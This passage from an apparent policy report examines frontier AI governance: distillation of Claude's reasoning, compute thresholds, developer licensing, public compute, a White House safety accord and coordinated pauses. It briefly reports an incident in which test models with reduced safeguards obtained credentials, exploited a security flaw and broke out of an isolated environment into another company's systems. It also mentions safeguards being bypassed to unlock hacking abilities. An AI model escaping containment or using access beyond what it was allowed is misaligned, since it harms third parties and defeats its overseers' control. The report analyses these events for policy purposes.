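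Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the reduction. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the fall could be due to distillers becoming harder to spot. Even a real cut of that size might leave distillers enough data. If the reduction applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies had collected by February, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could deliver significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

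Distillers can also switch suppliers. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because those had weaker safeguards. One developer's defences may therefore do little until other developers have similar ones, which is why the US agencies want developers to share information about suspicious accounts.

Legitimate customers can have to pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake, although its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). When distillation is rare, even that error rate can mean that many of the blocked requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the classifiers catch 95% of those. Out of a million requests, they would correctly block 950 and wrongly block up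 to 999, so up to about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. If one request in a hundred came from a distiller, that share would be at most about 9%.

The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This could do more harm than an open refusal, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing it.

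Identity checks avoid some of these problems. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who don't. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would hinder normal commercial use, and also warned against focusing on distillation at the expense of protecting model weights, whose theft would do far more damage.

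### Sanctions and the law

US politicians have proposed punishing the companies themselves. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, because nearly every AI company uses the technique and a ban would mainly protect the two or three largest American developers.

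Existing law offers those developers limited help. Sokhansanj argued that copyright does not protect a model's answers, because no person wrote them, and that patents are poorly suited to protecting them. Trade-secret law protects only information that a company keeps secret, and any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. A developer would have a better case under US computer-fraud law if a company used false identities to regain access after being cut off.

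Sokhansanj accepted that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained reasoning that the developer keeps hidden, but saw no evidence of this in July. Two months later, Anthropic alleged this in its accounts of Moonshot and DeepSeek. If Anthropic could prove it, the company might have a trade-secret claim that the February evidence did not support.

Sokhansanj also objected to giving developers ownership of their models' answers. The leading developers trained their models on other people's writing and on published research, and this ownership would let them stop others from learning in the same way. It could also leave fewer competitors at the frontier.

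Sanctions and better defences come too late for models already released. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in three versions of Qwen. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can keep using it and can train other models on its answers. A model trained on Kimi K3's answers would acquire some of whatever K3 learned from Claude, and no American developer could detect or block the requests to K3.

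## Governance models proposed for a frontier that few can afford

Most proposals for governing frontier AI take one of four forms. Lawmakers can regulate models that take a lot of computing to train, or the companies that spend the most on developing them. Governments can build models themselves, alone or together. The leading developers can agree to outside audits and slower growth. Each approach depends on a guess about how expensive frontier models will remain and how quickly others will copy them.

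| Approach | What it covers | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Models trained with more than a set number of operations | Capability keeps depending on very large training runs |
| Developer-based rules and licences | Companies above a set size or level of spending | A few rich companies stay ahead |
| Public or shared development | Models that governments build or pay for | Training costs level off, or copying stays cheap |
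| Audits and agreed pacing | Companies that sign up | A few companies stay well ahead of the rest |

### Rules triggered by training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), legislators favour this test because the operations used in training are easy to count and hard to fake. Developers can also estimate their number before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested.

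In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Developers above the threshold that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

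A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to reach every year. At Grok 4's estimated cost of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million in mid-2025. If computing per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 each year, the same run will cost about $14 million in mid-2030.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will cross such thresholds. It first projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, the price of computing and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest much as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay near the top.

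| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

These counts include only notable models that developers have made public. They also treat a base model and its post-trained versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model. A law that covered each version separately would apply to more models. Even in the conservative scenario, where spending on the largest run levels off, the number of models above the line rises sixfold in three years, so regulators would have to raise the line or supervise many more models.

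California's compute threshold is currently about a tenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to about 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2029 to maintain that ratio. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 new models a year would then exceed the threshold, a number that a regulator could manage.

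But a higher threshold would miss capabilities that worry lawmakers today, because the compute needed to reach them falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra at the end of 2029 with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for roughly $6 million. That run would be below even California's current threshold and less than 1/300 of the raised one, so a threshold meant to keep covering a particular dangerous capability would have to fall over time, even though following the newest models requires raising it.

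In 2024, Scharre expected limits on access to compute to slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it. He recommended combining these limits with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on certain trained models.

### How inference and copying weaken a threshold

A threshold for training compute is based on the assumption that training determines what a model can do. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this is less true now that developers also improve results by using more compute for each answer. Ord cites research in which a tenfold increase in inference compute helped as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, although the gains often levelled off after a few such increases. On that estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of California's threshold, could use ten times the inference compute to perform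 like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A model's performance can depend partly on how much the user is willing to pay. Someone might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one. A regulator who tests a model only at ordinary settings could miss what it can do at expensive ones.

Heavy inference also helps regulators by slowing the spread of new capabilities. If a model needs 100 times as much computation for each answer, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Ord expects this to reduce the immediate impact of a powerful new model and to make stolen or open weights less useful to anyone who wants to run them at scale. It would not stop someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as information for making a biological weapon.

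Developers may instead use the extra inference during training, by having one model generate data for the next. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used its o1 model this way to train o3. A threshold would capture this only if it counted the operations used to generate the data. Ord also expects governments to know less about the most advanced models if developers improve them internally.

Cheap copies of frontier models can fall below a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, and fine-tuning the model on a rival's answers would add very little compute. If copies take most of the market, a compute threshold will cover the developers that discover new capabilities but miss many of those that spread them.

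A threshold would still give regulators some warning. The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so tests of the largest models show roughly what anyone will be able to download half a year later. If growth in training slows, regulators will get less warning, because more developers will have similar amounts of compute and their models will differ mostly because of methods.

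### Rules for the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. A measure such as annual spending on AI research and development would determine which companies are covered. Those companies would have duties for how they develop, secure and use AI internally, as well as for what they sell.

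A July 2026 incident shows why internal use matters. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown security flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that regulators focus on the terms of a model's release, but this failure happened before any release.

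Spending is also easier for outsiders to check than training compute. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives audited figures for the company, while estimates of the compute behind a single model can be wrong by a factor of three. A spending test covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, which a count of operations in one training run can miss.

Suppose regulation applied only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on R&D compute. OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025 would put it well above that threshold, while Z.ai, at $216 million, and MiniMax would fall below it. But Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, which can find ways to attack unpatched browsers. A spending threshold exempts efficient imitators whose models are nearly as capable as the leaders', along with small companies that pose little risk.

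Lawmakers would also have to raise a spending threshold over time because budgets are growing, though more slowly than a compute threshold, which better chips make cheaper to reach. If Z.ai's spending tripled every year, as OpenAI's compute bill has, it would pass $1 billion in less than a year and a half.

California and New York already combine both approaches by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold. The revenue test excludes a university or start-up that manages one large run, but also a well-funded developer that has few paying customers because it gives its models away.

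### Licences for a few firms

A stricter version would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a frontier model. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable systems. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences the same year in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The United States briefly imposed something similar in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department reportedly acted because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted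 some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and international users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

The episode showed that a government can restrict a closed model within days. Because the government acted without published criteria, companies and public bodies in allied countries had no warning before they lost a service they relied on. France's president said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.

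Parts of a licensing system remain. A US executive order from June created a process for the government to review frontier models before release. Other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

Licences are easiest to run when there are few companies to supervise, but they could also keep the number small. The cost of applying is minor for a company of Anthropic's size but a serious burden for a newcomer, so a licence would add to the fixed costs that already favour large developers. It would also do little about models from abroad, since users who lose access to Claude can switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

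Regulators could try to control how people run open-weight models instead. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, told the US government in July that most users reach very large models through specialised cloud providers even when the weights are public. Those providers can check customers' identities, keep records and limit use. Few individuals own the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. But as methods improve, smaller models will reach the same capabilities, so these controls would also weaken over time.

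The association was arguing against limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government was reportedly considering. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open-weight models in a joint statement, saying that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. All of them have a commercial interest in the outcome, since open-weight models compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but bring business to companies that sell chips and computing.

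### What public money can buy

Governments could also reduce their dependence on a few companies by building computing centres for researchers and domestic firms, or by training their own models. The table compares Anthropic's compute bill of almost $40 billion a year with four national and regional programmes described by Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Stated budget | How long it would cover Anthropic's bill without growth |
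|---|---|---|
| UK public computing, to 2030 | £2 billion | 3–4 weeks |
| Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN | more than $100 billion planned | at least 2.5 years |
| United Arab Emirates, since early 2024 | about $148 billion, at home and abroad | 3.7 years |
| EU's InvestAI | €200 billion target | nearly 6 years |

The larger sums are less competitive than they look because they cover many projects over several years, and some of the money is only a target. If Anthropic's bill keeps growing about fourfold a year, even the EU's €200 billion would cover it for only about 19 months.

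Britain's public AI computing capacity grew within a year from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). At 30% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as the largest training runs of 2024 used. Matching the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra would take nearly five years. These times would be longer if the 21 exaFLOPS figure counts less precise arithmetic than most training uses.

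The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. If the chips were equally fast, one gigafactory could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four and a half months. But after two more years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would occupy all five for nearly two years, and European researchers and companies would want to use them for other work too.

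Public projects also have to compete for scarce chips, so a government that approves funding in 2027 might wait years for the newest hardware. If private demand collapsed, governments could buy chips and data centres cheaply, and public projects would look much more practical.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by CNAS involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre may no longer need American cloud companies but still depend on American chips.

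For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of independence. A government could spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computing centres that run open-weight models for public services and critical infrastructure. Adapting such a model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and testing models and training specialists costs tens of millions a year. These figures are rough but small enough that errors would not change the conclusion.

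This plan works well if cheap copies remain available. It would fail gradually if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, or if the US government restricted the use of those weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and own enough chips to run them. A country that did so would keep the models it had but could fall behind on newer ones.

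### A "CERN for AI" and a joint developer

Several countries could pool their money. Supporters often call for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of equipment that none would build alone. The European Commission used the phrase when it announced its gigafactories in 2025. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks.

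Pooling raises a project's starting budget, but the budget has to keep growing for the project to stay at the frontier. A frontier model loses most of its advantage within a year, whereas a particle accelerator can produce new results for decades. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues used, a project that started level with the leaders and never increased its budget would be almost two and a half years behind after five years.

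Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to the American GPS system because the United States could deny them access. The comparison explains why allies might pay for their own AI, but it is less useful for estimating the cost because a rival satellite system, unlike frontier AI, does not have to be several times larger every year.

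A shared project would be more realistic if training costs levelled off. The members could then catch up over several years, and even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give them something to fall back on. If costs keep more than tripling, the project would have to either ask its members for much more money or fall further behind.

A more ambitious approach is to stop the race instead of joining it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. In its scenarios for advanced AI, the European think tank CFG imagined a related binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict development above a certain threshold to designated international companies or prohibit it altogether.

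An exclusive developer would not need to match anyone's spending, so its members could choose its pace and budget. Enforcement would be difficult because, to prevent others from reaching a given capability, members would have to lower the agreement's compute limit by about two thirds every year as algorithms improve. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²³ after five years. By 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors would have to monitor a large part of the industry. The agreement would work best if reaching that capability kept requiring huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

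### The White House accord and outside audits

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

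The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the companies could meet every deadline without an audit taking place.

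The accord also doesn't say who may be an auditor or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both comply even if one commissioned a thorough investigation and the other a narrow review from a firm that had helped design its controls. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and reports that state what the auditor did not examine.

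Seven companies made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023. Those promises also did not settle who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended to keep the commitments in force until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later there is still no such federal law. President Trump opposes one and called the new accord "morally binding", while Congress remains deadlocked (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

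The accord has some advantages over a compute threshold. Its audits cover a company's controls during training as well as after release, so they could catch the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They also remain relevant when a developer improves a model through inference instead of a larger training run.

Its main weakness is its membership. The six companies do not include Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, or any Chinese developers, so the accord does not cover the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The most dangerous models will appear first at companies the accord covers if the six stay well ahead, but if copies catch up, customers and criminals can choose a model from a company that has made no commitments.

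Britain is seeking wider agreement through a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to negotiate during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham said in November that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact could reach developers that the accord leaves out, but a group that large may agree only on general principles.

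Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the leading developers that have already signed principles of that kind. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that they accepted ten Dumfries House Principles on human-centred AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### What one developer's delay can achieve

Some developers have also called for slower growth at the frontier. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model acts as intended). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in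 research on more capable ones.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and much of the progress in AI comes from such research. Its rivals are also not pausing. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security.

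Pausing can also be expensive for the company that does it. Frontier models on OpenRouter lose half their revenue share within 12 weeks. If Anthropic's existing models lost share at that rate, their share would fall by about 29% in six weeks. A chip shortage reduces the cost of a pause, because the developer can use idle training capacity to serve customers. Anthropic had been renting expensive short-term capacity, so it had a use for spare chips.

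If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. But open-weight models are only months behind, so a joint pause of a year could let followers catch up and move ahead. Followers that rely heavily on published methods and on distillation, which means training on the answers of the leaders' models, would slow down too once they had nothing new to copy. How long a pause could last therefore depends partly on how much followers rely on distillation, which remains uncertain.

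### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

US antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, though each may decide on its own to slow down. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Matching public statements do not by themselves amount to an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need stronger evidence. The suit may still make company lawyers cautious about joint talks on safety.

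The subscribers are concerned partly because a slowdown could save the companies a lot of money. If training compute grew 2× a year instead of 5×, and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the cost of a frontier run would rise by about a third each year instead of more than tripling. Customers would wait longer for better models while paying for the existing ones. A court or regulator might find it hard to tell a pause made for safety from one made to protect profits.

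Before the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for companies to share information about security flaws or agree on testing methods. An agreement to limit training would be much harder to defend, because it would directly restrict how the companies compete.

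The companies would face much less antitrust risk if the government ordered the slowdown, because each would be obeying the law instead of following an agreement with its rivals. Such an order would probably require legislation, and Congress has yet to agree on far milder rules.
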